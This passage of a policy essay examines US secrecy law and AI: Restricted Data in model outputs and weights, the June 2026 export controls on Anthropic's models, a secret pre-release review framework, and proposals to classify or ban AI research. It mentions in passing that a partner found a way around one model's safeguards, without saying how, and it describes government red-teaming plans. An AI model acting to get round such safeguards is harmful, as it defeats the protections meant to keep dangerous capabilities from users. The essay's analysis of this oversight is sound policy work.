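In a criminal case, prosecutors would also have to prove that the developer at least had reason to believe someone would use the data to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson think Judge Warren more or less assumed the magazine had such a reason once he found the article dangerous. AI companies have also publicly warned that their models may help people build weapons. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it was substantially closer to such risks than a year before. A prosecutor could quote that warning, which gives companies a reason to say less about danger. But a general warning does not show that a company knew a particular answer contained a weapon secret, and a jury would need much stronger proof than Warren did.

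How much of a model would be secret depends largely on whether the developer releases its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so Zhang and Henderson think perhaps only the answers would be secret. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model, and filtering is extremely difficult. If people can get nuclear secrets out of published weights, the weights themselves may be born secret from the moment training put the information there.

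On that theory, a company could hold Restricted Data without knowing it until someone asked the model the right question and a person with a clearance recognized the answer. By then the weights might be on thousands of computers, and the company could not take them back. It is also unclear how a court would separate the secret part of the weights from the rest, because a model does not store a fact in one place as a document does.

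### Why outsiders cannot test for nuclear secrets

A university researcher who wants to know whether an AI model would help someone build a nuclear bomb has to question the model, judge its answers and publish the results. The Atomic Energy Act hinders each of these steps.

If the model gives a good answer, the researcher may now have Restricted Data and cannot share it with anyone without authorization. That includes most colleagues and probably the developer's own safety staff, even though their model produced it. The researcher also cannot tell whether the answer is right, because the facts needed to check it are secret. Someone with a clearance could tell but would not be allowed to say. The researcher would also need the Department of Energy to review the results before publishing them. Even a report that the model got a detail wrong could help a reader by ruling out one possibility.

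Outsiders can still test whether a model refuses dangerous questions, or how well it answers questions about public nuclear physics. These tests are useful, but they do not show whether the model contains nuclear secrets. Only the government and people it has cleared can lawfully find that out, so the public has to rely on officials and companies to report the results.

Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and tell developers how to check their models. They write that private talks with officials might work for a few large companies, but smaller ones will reach the same point without those contacts. They think the most urgent cases are models with published weights and AI systems that can do research with tools and might rebuild a secret on their own. They also wonder whether restricting information still makes sense if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct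 nuclear secrets, and suggest governments might do better to intervene at a later stage.

The Atomic Energy Act may stop states from filling gaps in federal rules on AI and nuclear weapons. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI developers liable for mass deaths from weapons their models helped create. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law might have overridden the part covering nuclear weapons anyway, because the Act has no clause preserving state rules on the subject.

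### Patent secrecy and AI

The Invention Secrecy Act covers any kind of invention, so the Patent Office could put a new way of training or using an AI model under a secrecy order. The published figures do not show whether it has, because they sort orders by type and by the agency that asked for them, not by technology. The examiners' list is classified, and inventors under orders stay silent. The jump in new orders in 2024 is unexplained, so it is not evidence of AI secrecy.

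An AI company can also avoid the Act easily, by keeping its training methods as trade secrets and never applying for a patent.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Export controls require government permission to send goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to Mythos 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic had released both days earlier. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government acted because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied.

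The order applied to all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company took both models offline worldwide, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. The order therefore cut off Americans too, much as the export rules of the 1990s had for encryption code on the internet.

The government relaxed the order in stages. Anthropic announced on 26 June that it could give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side said what had changed technically.

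The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first major use of export control laws against AI models themselves, since earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware. It was much less secret than a patent secrecy order, because everyone knew about it and Anthropic could argue about it in public. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but in a letter about lifting them, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models." The promise about future models may matter more than the shutdown.

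OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was launching GPT-5.6 at about the same time and agreed to a government request to limit the first release to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers." The company also warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

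### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed an order on reviewing AI models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The order deals mainly with cybersecurity, because the newest models can find weaknesses in software that people have overlooked for years.

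Trump told several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at cyber attack and defence, and to set a threshold. A model above it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under it, a company can:

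- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- help the government choose those trusted partners.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Trump's order also bars the government from using this part of it to create a mandatory licence for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. The government therefore cannot use it to stop someone from publishing, as it could with the Atomic Energy Act. The secrecy protects the government's own tests, and AI companies can still publish their research.

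*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form, but companies may not feel free to refuse. Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department while its two best models were under export controls, and other companies could see that this had happened.

The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Trump did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money, and that the review will miss models if major developers decline to take part. It also warns that federal systems holding many sensitive details about AI models could become a target for attackers. In early August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

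Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive." The disclosure was voluntary, since neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, with exemptions for classified information and some other material. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over presidential power, requested the framework in August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies can release products and which customers can have them.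 The claim about authority is hard to assess while the government keeps its legal reasoning secret.

The White House replied that some of the tests could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also quotes a spokesperson as saying that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material either. The government would need a reason other than national security to withhold unclassified rules.

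The first release of records, in mid-September, had 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

That month the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

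| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | Classified; protected by a cybersecurity statute; internal deliberations or legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming approved partners, June to September 2026 | 46 | Classified; protected by a cybersecurity statute; confidential business information |

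The only record the government offered on its legal authority is a draft order that predates the signed order by nine days. The government withheld the draft, citing privilege rather than classification. The public therefore cannot see how the government explains its own power, although a view about what the law allows is not a cyber secret.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. Judges often defer to the government on classified material, so Protect Democracy is more likely to obtain the draft order and the list of partners than the tests. Even if it wins, the public might learn little about how the review works in practice, since the framework is only seven pages long.

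### Should the framework stay secret?

Few people argue that the government should publish everything. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes the order but accepts that secret tests stop adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A company that knew the exact questions could also train its model to pass the tests. A column in Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

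The same column argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify an AI model as safe. If that is true, the case for secrecy is weaker, because outside experts could help more now, while officials are still working out how to test these models, than later.

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks a security review before release is reasonable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), she asks for rules about the process but would let the technical tests stay secret. Her model is the old export rules on encryption. For decades the government published the key length at which a product needed a licence, so companies knew their duties, but kept its assessment methods classified.

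She wants the government to say publicly what makes a model covered, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. A review should have a fixed limit, after which the company can release the model unless officials name a legal power to stop it. The government should also publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These disclosures would not show an attacker how the tests work.

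The hardest of these is the threshold. Earlier rules used the amount of computing in training, usually 10^26 operations. A company can measure that in advance, but it can train a model with just under that amount, or make a model much more capable afterwards with little extra computing. De Mooy would keep such a number only as a first screen. A secret test of what a model can do is harder to evade, but a developer may not know whether the review applies until the model exists.

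Her main warning is that the informal process could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". In the two months before the framework was due, the government had restricted Anthropic's models for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for two weeks, without published criteria. About 100 organizations had early access, and nobody outside had been told why they were chosen over others. She thinks companies complied because resisting would probably have hurt them more.

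The evidence on whether the review will last is mixed. No statute backs the order, and a later president can cancel it in a day, as Trump did with President Biden's main AI order in January 2025. But Anthropic's promise covers future models, and companies that have built their release schedules around the review may keep submitting models out of habit or caution. Some may like being able to tell customers that their models have been through a government security check. De Mooy's examples predate the framework. If the framework contains fixed deadlines and criteria, it might already resolve some of her questions, but the government would have to publish it for anyone to know.

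So little information is available that people are guessing even about which models the review covers. Allen describes it as a review of models whose code is not public. If that is right, the review leaves out models with published weights, which nobody can recall if something goes wrong. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the process a de facto licensing system. In mid-October he was still asking which models it covered, who had seen the framework, and whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments.

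### The encryption discoveries of December 2026

No law required anyone to keep what may be the most important secret about AI in late 2026. On 2 December the National Security Agency warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in current encryption, which protects everything from bank payments to military messages. The companies had reported them privately to the government. The agency called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. In a joint statement the same day, the agency and two other federal offices said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat."

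The two messages are compatible, because a weakness can be serious for secrets that must last for decades without letting anyone read today's bank traffic. But outsiders cannot check whether that is true here, because nobody has published the method or named the companies. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that an official confirmed the finding is different from one Anthropic had published that week. So within days, AI companies published one discovery about codes and held back another.

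The Journal reports that the companies disclosed their discoveries privately, and it mentions no secrecy order. One could still exist, since a company under a patent secrecy order could not discuss its invention. But neither of the 1940s powers fits well unless the companies had applied for patents on their discoveries. The arrangement looks more like the voluntary review that followed the cryptography disputes of the 1970s. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that several large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the move to stronger encryption.

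Security researchers commonly keep a weakness secret until people can fix it, so the secrecy has a natural end. But a weakness in encryption could stay useful to spies long after every network has switched to a new method, because switching doesn't protect messages that have already been stolen. The National Security Agency believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later.

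Voluntary secrecy also depends on the companies' own security. A Reuters story published in Daily Sabah on 4 December cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 of 5 on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is right, a hostile government might be able to steal the method from the companies that found it. A secrecy order would not by itself prevent the theft, because it only forbids disclosure.

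The day before, officials had met the six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. Both sides repeated that the threat to encryption was not immediate and widespread, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House published deadlines for the companies to hire outside auditors and set up board committees, which shows it can be open about a voluntary AI programme when it wants to be.

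### Bills in Congress

Some proposals in Congress would make the government's dealings with AI companies more open. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in July 2026, would require independent audits and security testing of the most capable models, and more transparency about them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. De Mooy mentions both as partial answers to the executive order's secrecy.

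The AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act, sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Sara Jacobs (D-California), deals directly with nuclear secrets. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reported in August that, under the act, the Department of Energy's national laboratories would test large developers' models for nuclear risks before public release, look for ways around their safeguards, and plan how to respond to problems.

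The bill would apply to companies that had invested $2 billion in AI over five years or had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. (KSL gives this as operations per second, but the threshold is normally a total for the whole training run.) OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta would probably qualify. The bill would protect their trade secrets. Andrew Caprio, who works for Maloy, said the bill was about research and did not put guardrails on AI, which lawmakers could discuss later.

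The bill defines an "AI nuclear incident" to include a model giving technical help that could let someone unlawfully obtain a nuclear weapon and, separately, "the generation of restricted data." A model could therefore cause an incident by producing a fact that is useless to a bomb-maker but still legally secret. This is a low threshold, but the Department of Energy can easily apply it because the Department already decides what is Restricted Data.

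The laboratories would also solve part of the problem that outside testers face. Their staff can have clearances, so they can lawfully compare a model's output with the real design and recognize a secret. University researchers still could not do this. The public would learn the results only if the Department or the company released them, and a useful description of a nuclear incident might itself be Restricted Data.

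## Should AI research be classified on the nuclear model?

The government has so far controlled AI models and what they produce. Some researchers want it to control the research as well, so that a new way of training AI could be secret, or even illegal, before anyone published it. Three detailed proposals appeared between September 2025 and June 2026, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on all three. He and his colleagues believe that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, could wipe out humanity, so they accept restrictions that would be hard to justify against a smaller danger.

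Nuclear secrecy law is a poor model for AI research in general. Officials could not define the dangerous ideas in advance as clearly as the Atomic Energy Act defines weapons data, and rivals would probably catch up within months. The model better suits a narrow finding with an obvious danger, such as a way to break encryption.

### What the proposals would do

Mark and Scher (2025) suggest in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress could let federal agencies classify AI research wherever it takes place, including in universities and private companies. Researchers could publish their findings only after the government had declassified them, and publishing earlier would carry the same consequences as disclosing other classified information. The Atomic Energy Act is their precedent, but they do not settle whether AI research would be secret from creation or only after an official had classified it.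 If it were secret from creation, a researcher could commit a crime by describing an idea to a colleague before any official had heard of it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further than classification and would stop much of the research altogether. Classification lets people with clearances continue their work in secret, as weapons scientists do, but the draft treaty would bind governments as well as companies. It would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on ways of training across scattered computers that could escape monitoring, and on improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. It would exempt work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

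An international technical body would decide which restricted work governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Governments could not let anyone fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The United States and China would sit on an executive council above this body, and either could veto its decisions. In urgent cases the body's director could widen the restrictions at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

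The proposed treaty has no end date. A review conference would meet every three years, and the council could amend the text only if all its members agreed. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the articles on revision and duration include no such test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign.

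In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 methods governments could use to check whether others were obeying a ban of this kind, from rewards for whistleblowers to sting operations, and warns that some may prove undesirable. Under one method, companies and researchers whose permitted work is close to the banned kind would submit their results to inspectors before publication, and the inspectors could use software to speed up the checking. Scher cites both the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents for this method, but ranks it eighth of the twelve he lists for known organizations, behind automated checks of computer code and resident auditors.

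| Proposal | Who decides | What it covers | Whom it binds | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (Mark and Scher) | An agency that Congress authorizes | AI research that the agency considers dangerous | Universities and companies as well as the government | The agency declassifies the research; no end date |
| Research ban (Scher and colleagues) | An international body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify | Governments that sign, and everyone under their jurisdiction | No end date; the council can amend it, and countries can withdraw |
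| Review before publication (Scher) | Inspectors under an international agreement | Results of permitted work close to the banned kind | Organizations and researchers that inspectors consider high-risk | No separate end date |

### Would a classification law survive in court?

Mark and Scher first ask whether AI research is speech. They expect the First Amendment to cover research at universities, because courts have long protected academic freedom. It probably covers company research too, though perhaps less strongly. They also expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write them, read them and argue about them. They think a model's weights get no such protection, because weights are instructions to a machine. Here they rely partly on the Ninth Circuit's 1999 opinion in Bernstein's encryption case, which the court later withdrew. If they are right, the government could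 more easily stop a company from releasing a model than stop its engineers from publishing a paper on how they built it.

Classifying a document does not stop a newspaper from printing it. The Pentagon Papers were classified when the *New York Times* obtained them, and the government still had to ask the courts for an order against publication. Mark and Scher conclude that classification becomes a prior restraint when the government enforces it. They call it a "classic" prior restraint, a direct ban on publishing, as distinct from a licensing system that requires people to apply for permission first.

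To justify a direct ban on publishing AI research, the government would have to show, under the test from the Pentagon Papers case, that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the *Progressive* case, it could point to the destructive power of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and they found no clear precedent for banning speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction.

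A method for breaking encryption might come closer, because attackers could try to use it as soon as they read it. But when the National Security Agency and two other offices discussed such discoveries in December 2026, they said there was no immediate and widespread threat, and a publisher's lawyer would certainly quote that statement.

The government would also need a law authorizing it to classify AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency reshape the electricity market under a general phrase in the Clean Air Act, because Congress had not clearly authorized it to decide such a major question. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. From these rulings, Mark and Scher infer that no agency has that power today. They also doubt that a president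 could use the Defense Production Act for this, as President Biden did for his 2023 AI order, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for defence.

They want Congress to let the new agency skip several steps that normally slow federal rules. White House review can take 90 days before the public sees a proposal and another 90 afterwards. Public comment usually takes 30 to 60 days and sometimes 180. The agency would also need approval for any standard questions it put to companies. They say this can take 208 days, but that total leaves out the final 60-day review, which brings it to 268. Such delays are a problem when AI changes so quickly. But a comment period is often the only chance outsiders have to object before a rule takes effect, and a secrecy agency would need outside criticism more than most.

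The Constitution also requires a fair procedure when the government takes away something a person has a right to, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. Mark and Scher think a classification law could copy the release procedures of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act. This is too optimistic, because under the current nuclear rules the Department of Energy both decides what is secret and hears appeals over its documents.

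They still think Congress could write a law that survives if it avoided blanket bans and covered only research that met the Pentagon Papers test. One judge accepted such an argument when he granted the *Progressive* injunction, and the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules are still in force. But the rules' survival is weaker support than it seems, because they have hardly been challenged. Prosecutors avoid cases that might reveal more secrets in court. When Ben-Ami Kadish was arrested in 2008 for passing documents to Israel, some containing Restricted Data, prosecutors charged him with espionage and did not use the Atomic Energy Act.

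Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to organizations on its terrorist list. The government did not have to prove that those organizations were about to attack the United States. But Mark and Scher use the case to defend licences for releasing AI models. The risk of future harm can justify a licensing system with safeguards like those in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case, but it probably cannot justify a direct ban on publication.

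Their summary calls classification a sound policy, but elsewhere they say it rests on "unsteady footing", which is more accurate. Narrowing the law would improve its chances in court but exempt most of what the draft treaty is meant to stop. For example, a paper on how to train AI with half the computing power might bring superintelligence closer, but the government could hardly show that it would cause immediate damage.

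### How AI research differs from nuclear research

Even a law that survived in court might not keep much secret. Nuclear secrecy had advantages that AI secrecy would mostly lack.

The Atomic Energy Act covers information about particular physical things, chiefly weapons and the materials for them. The draft treaty instead restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence, which nobody has built. Officials would have to guess which ideas lead there. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from a 2017 paper by Google researchers about machine translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. An official applying the treaty's exemption for particular applications might well have let the paper through.

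Researchers may not recognize a dangerous idea either. Scher reports evidence that several of the most important advances work differently in small experiments than in large ones, so the people who first test an idea may not know how important it is. He leaves it to others to specify which research governments should restrict. Supporters can reply that the technical body would answer researchers' questions and could change the boundary within days. The treaty also has a more practical provision, which would limit medium-sized training runs to a list of approved methods, so officials would not have to predict which new ones were dangerous. But that works only on computers that inspectors can monitor, and it does not help a professor find out whether a paper is legal.

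McMahon's committee faced a similar problem in 1946 and responded by restricting nearly everything. Officials could do the same with AI, but they would be restricting a field that many more people work in.

Nuclear secrecy's second advantage was that a country with a bomb design still needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Specialized chips have a similar role in AI, and their supply is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The treaty would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

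But people can do much of the research with too few chips to be counted under the treaty. According to a 2025 analysis that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

Supporters can answer that a discovery still has to be turned into a finished model. Many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones, and 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the amount of computing at which the treaty bans training. Controls on chips would then guard the last step, as controls on plutonium do for bombs. But chip controls protect less each year, because the computing needed for a given level of AI ability has been falling about threefold annually. At that rate, five years from now, 16 chips could do what takes nearly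 3,900 today. Better bomb designs also need less plutonium, but the savings are much smaller. Scher and colleagues give the falling need for computing as their main reason for restricting research as well as chips, and their reasoning is sound if superintelligence is as dangerous as they think.

Nuclear officials also had more left to hide. The basic physics of fission was public by 1940, but the government developed the bomb in a secret project. AI companies, by contrast, have built on years of open research. If the leading companies stopped publishing or leaking their methods, Scher writes, outsiders could still learn from open-source developers, who are perhaps several months behind. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and no treaty can recall, each took at least four times as much computing to train as the treaty would allow for a new model.

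The treaty would let people keep using existing models, because its purpose is to prevent the next ones. The graphite measurement of 1940 shows that withholding one result can matter even when most of the science is public. Whether an AI secret could matter as much depends on how hard it would be for others to find. Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to protect. A method that someone can explain in one sentence is much harder to keep secret than the plans for an enrichment plant.

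After the war, nearly everyone who knew how to build an atomic bomb had learned it under government secrecy rules. Today private companies employ most of the people who know how to build the best AI models. Scher and colleagues found 2,708 names on the contributor lists for six leading models, and estimated that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total. About a fifth of the listed contributors (544) worked on the three Chinese models, and an American secrecy law could not bind them. American companies also employ foreign nationals, as the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models showed.

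These small numbers give supporters one of their better arguments. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced research, and governments could plausibly keep track of that many. Because most researchers obey the law and need investors, he guesses that a ban would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative. But even severe penalties cannot stop every insider. Mark and Scher mention Jack Teixeira, a National Guardsman with a clearance, who shared secret military documents in online chat rooms before his arrest in 2023.

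Scher expects that by the time an agreement took effect, AI systems would be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it. The number of human experts would then be a poor measure of how many researchers there were. Governments would face fewer legal objections to monitoring an AI system than to monitoring a person, but someone could copy the system in moments and hide it more easily than a research team.

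The greatest difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be how quickly rivals catch up. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb, even with help from spies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped work on advanced AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Scher's 2026 estimate for open-source developers is also a matter of months. He adds that companies' security probably could not withstand a determined attack by a powerful government, so the main rival might obtain a secret even sooner.

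Suppose a foreign rival needs six months to match an American method that the government keeps secret for two years. For the last 18 months, secrecy would mainly affect American academics and small companies, plus any terrorists or weaker countries that had not found the method themselves. The study of patent secrecy orders from 1982 to 2000 found similar harm to American inventors.

Scher and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the short lead. They argue that if one country can gain only six months, all countries must stop together. This is a good argument against relying on an American classification law to prevent superintelligence. It is a weaker argument against classifying research to slow down criminals who could not develop the methods themselves, which is one of the purposes Mark and Scher give.

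### Secrecy, debate and trust

Critics also worry that secrecy would lead to worse decisions about AI. Zaidi and Dafoe's point about the Baruch Plan, that secrecy can damage deliberation and trust, also applies to AI. If the best evidence about what AI can do were secret, most of the scientists who could find mistakes in it would never see it, and voters would have to take the government's word that the danger justified the secrecy.

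The proposals would be hard to combine for the same reason. The treaty depends on American and Chinese inspectors learning what the other country's researchers are doing, and it would protect anyone who reported a hidden project. A classification law would aim to keep such information from China. An American who told the treaty's inspectors about a secret American project could therefore commit a crime under the classification law by making a report that the treaty protects. Congress could write an exception, but it would have to decide which aim mattered more.

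Enforcement itself could do harm. The methods Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, interviews, lie detectors and secure workplaces where people cannot take their phones. He warns that governments could misuse such methods for political repression, or carelessly suppress legitimate research. The FBI's postwar checks on students show that this concern is plausible.

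Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule than their controls are. They argue that perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence and gain unrivalled economic and military power. To limit abuse, Scher and colleagues would keep the controls narrow and share them among countries. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power in that way. If it is decades away, people would live with the surveillance for a long time with little protection in return. The two governments with vetoes would also gain considerable power over science everywhere.

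### What the 1954 Act suggests

Two fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, take the opposite lesson from nuclear history. Their National Interest article, *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025), praises the 1954 Act for letting private companies develop nuclear technology under federal oversight. In their view, a country competing with another great power needs clear, central rules that encourage business. They credit the Act with helping the United States safely lead in both civilian and military nuclear technology.

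Congress loosened the controls in 1954, while the Cold War was still dangerous, and the release of information on civilian nuclear power soon followed. This counts against the idea that secrecy laws can only grow stricter. Mark and Scher similarly use these changes to argue that information that is "born secret" need not stay secret forever.

In 1954 Congress loosened the nuclear secrecy rules where companies wanted to build something and had the president's support. It kept the broad definition of Restricted Data and set no end date for the secrecy, and officials released information on uranium enrichment much more slowly than on reactors. AI companies would have more influence than the reactor companies of 1954 did, since they already have products, customers and money for lobbying. A classification law might therefore loosen quickly for them but remain in place for academics and small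 firms, who would have less influence over what officials released. The law would also have to loosen much sooner than the eight years that passed between the two nuclear laws, or the research would be out of date before anyone could use it.

### Limits that Congress could write into a law

The secrecy powers of the 1940s have lasted mainly because secrecy continues unless someone acts to end it. Congress could avoid that mistake in a new law by making secrecy end unless someone acts to extend it.

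A law classifying AI research could have an end date, so that supporters would have to win another vote to keep it. Each secret would need a time limit too. Officials issued an average of about 120 patent secrecy orders a year from 2015 to 2024, leaving out 2019. At that rate, if every order ended within 25 years, no more than about 3,000 (25 × 120) could be in force at once. There were 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, so the limit would probably end about half of them. Without a limit, and with 0.5 percent of orders ending each year, the total would eventually approach 24,000.

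The 25-year rule would not limit how many orders officials issue. If they issued 356 every year, as in 2024, the number in force would level off at 8,900. The number of new orders would need separate scrutiny.

Twenty-five years would be far too long to keep a method of training AI secret. If competitors catch up within months, a limit of 18 months would be generous, and at 120 restrictions a year, at most 180 would be in force at once. The treaty's 30-day limit on emergency changes is a good start, but once the council approved a restriction, either the United States or China could block its removal. Mark and Scher recommend that licences for AI models lapse unless companies renew them in time, so that companies do not gain a permanent right to them. The government's right to keep a finding secret could lapse in the same way.

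The best objection to end dates is that a dangerous method may become more dangerous with age, because chips get cheaper and a small group might later be able to afford what only a large company can do today. That is a good reason to exempt instructions for weapons from end dates. It is a weaker reason to exempt general training methods, which rivals will usually have found for themselves by the time the limit expires.

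Some secrets would need to last longer than the limit, and officials would have to justify extending them. Agencies renew patent secrecy orders each year without having to give inventors reasons. Reviewing all 6,471 orders means about 26 every working day, which leaves little time for thought. If orders came up for renewal every five years and ended after 25 years, officials would review at most 480 a year, or about two a day. They could then write down what harm they expected and check whether foreign researchers had already published the same idea. Someone outside the office that requested secrecy should decide, since that office has the most to lose if a release goes wrong.

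Congress could also require yearly figures, as critics of the 2026 AI testing framework have suggested. For AI research, it would be useful to know how many papers officials reviewed, how many they restricted, how long reviews took and how old the remaining restrictions were. The Patent Office's yearly totals don't include the age of restrictions. A foreign government would learn little from the figures if officials grouped them broadly enough.

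Outside review matters most for people who never agreed to keep government secrets. If Congress applied the *Freedman* safeguards, the government would have to go to court to stop publication, and an author could publish if officials missed a short deadline. The judge would need technical experts with security clearances who did not work for the agency. Judge Warren refused this kind of help in the *Progressive* case. The draft treaty lets researchers ask where the boundary lies but gives them no judge to appeal to. Scher suggests an international judge to approve searches, and that judge could also hear appeals over publication.

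Compensation is the least developed part of the proposals. Mark and Scher note that the Constitution might require the government to pay companies for models it kept off the market, but they leave the question for others. A scientist with an unpublished paper would find it even harder to prove a loss than James Constant did with his radar invention. Scher and colleagues suggest paying restricted researchers to do other work, as an international centre set up in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

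A fixed yearly payment would be simpler for private inventors under patent secrecy orders, since they would not have to prove what a secret was worth. The government issued 76 of these "John Doe" orders from 2020 to 2024, or about 15 a year. At that rate, a 25-year limit would hold the number in force to about 380, and paying each inventor $50,000 a year would cost at most $19 million annually. If the money came from the budget of the agency that wanted the secrecy, the agency would have a reason to review its old orders.
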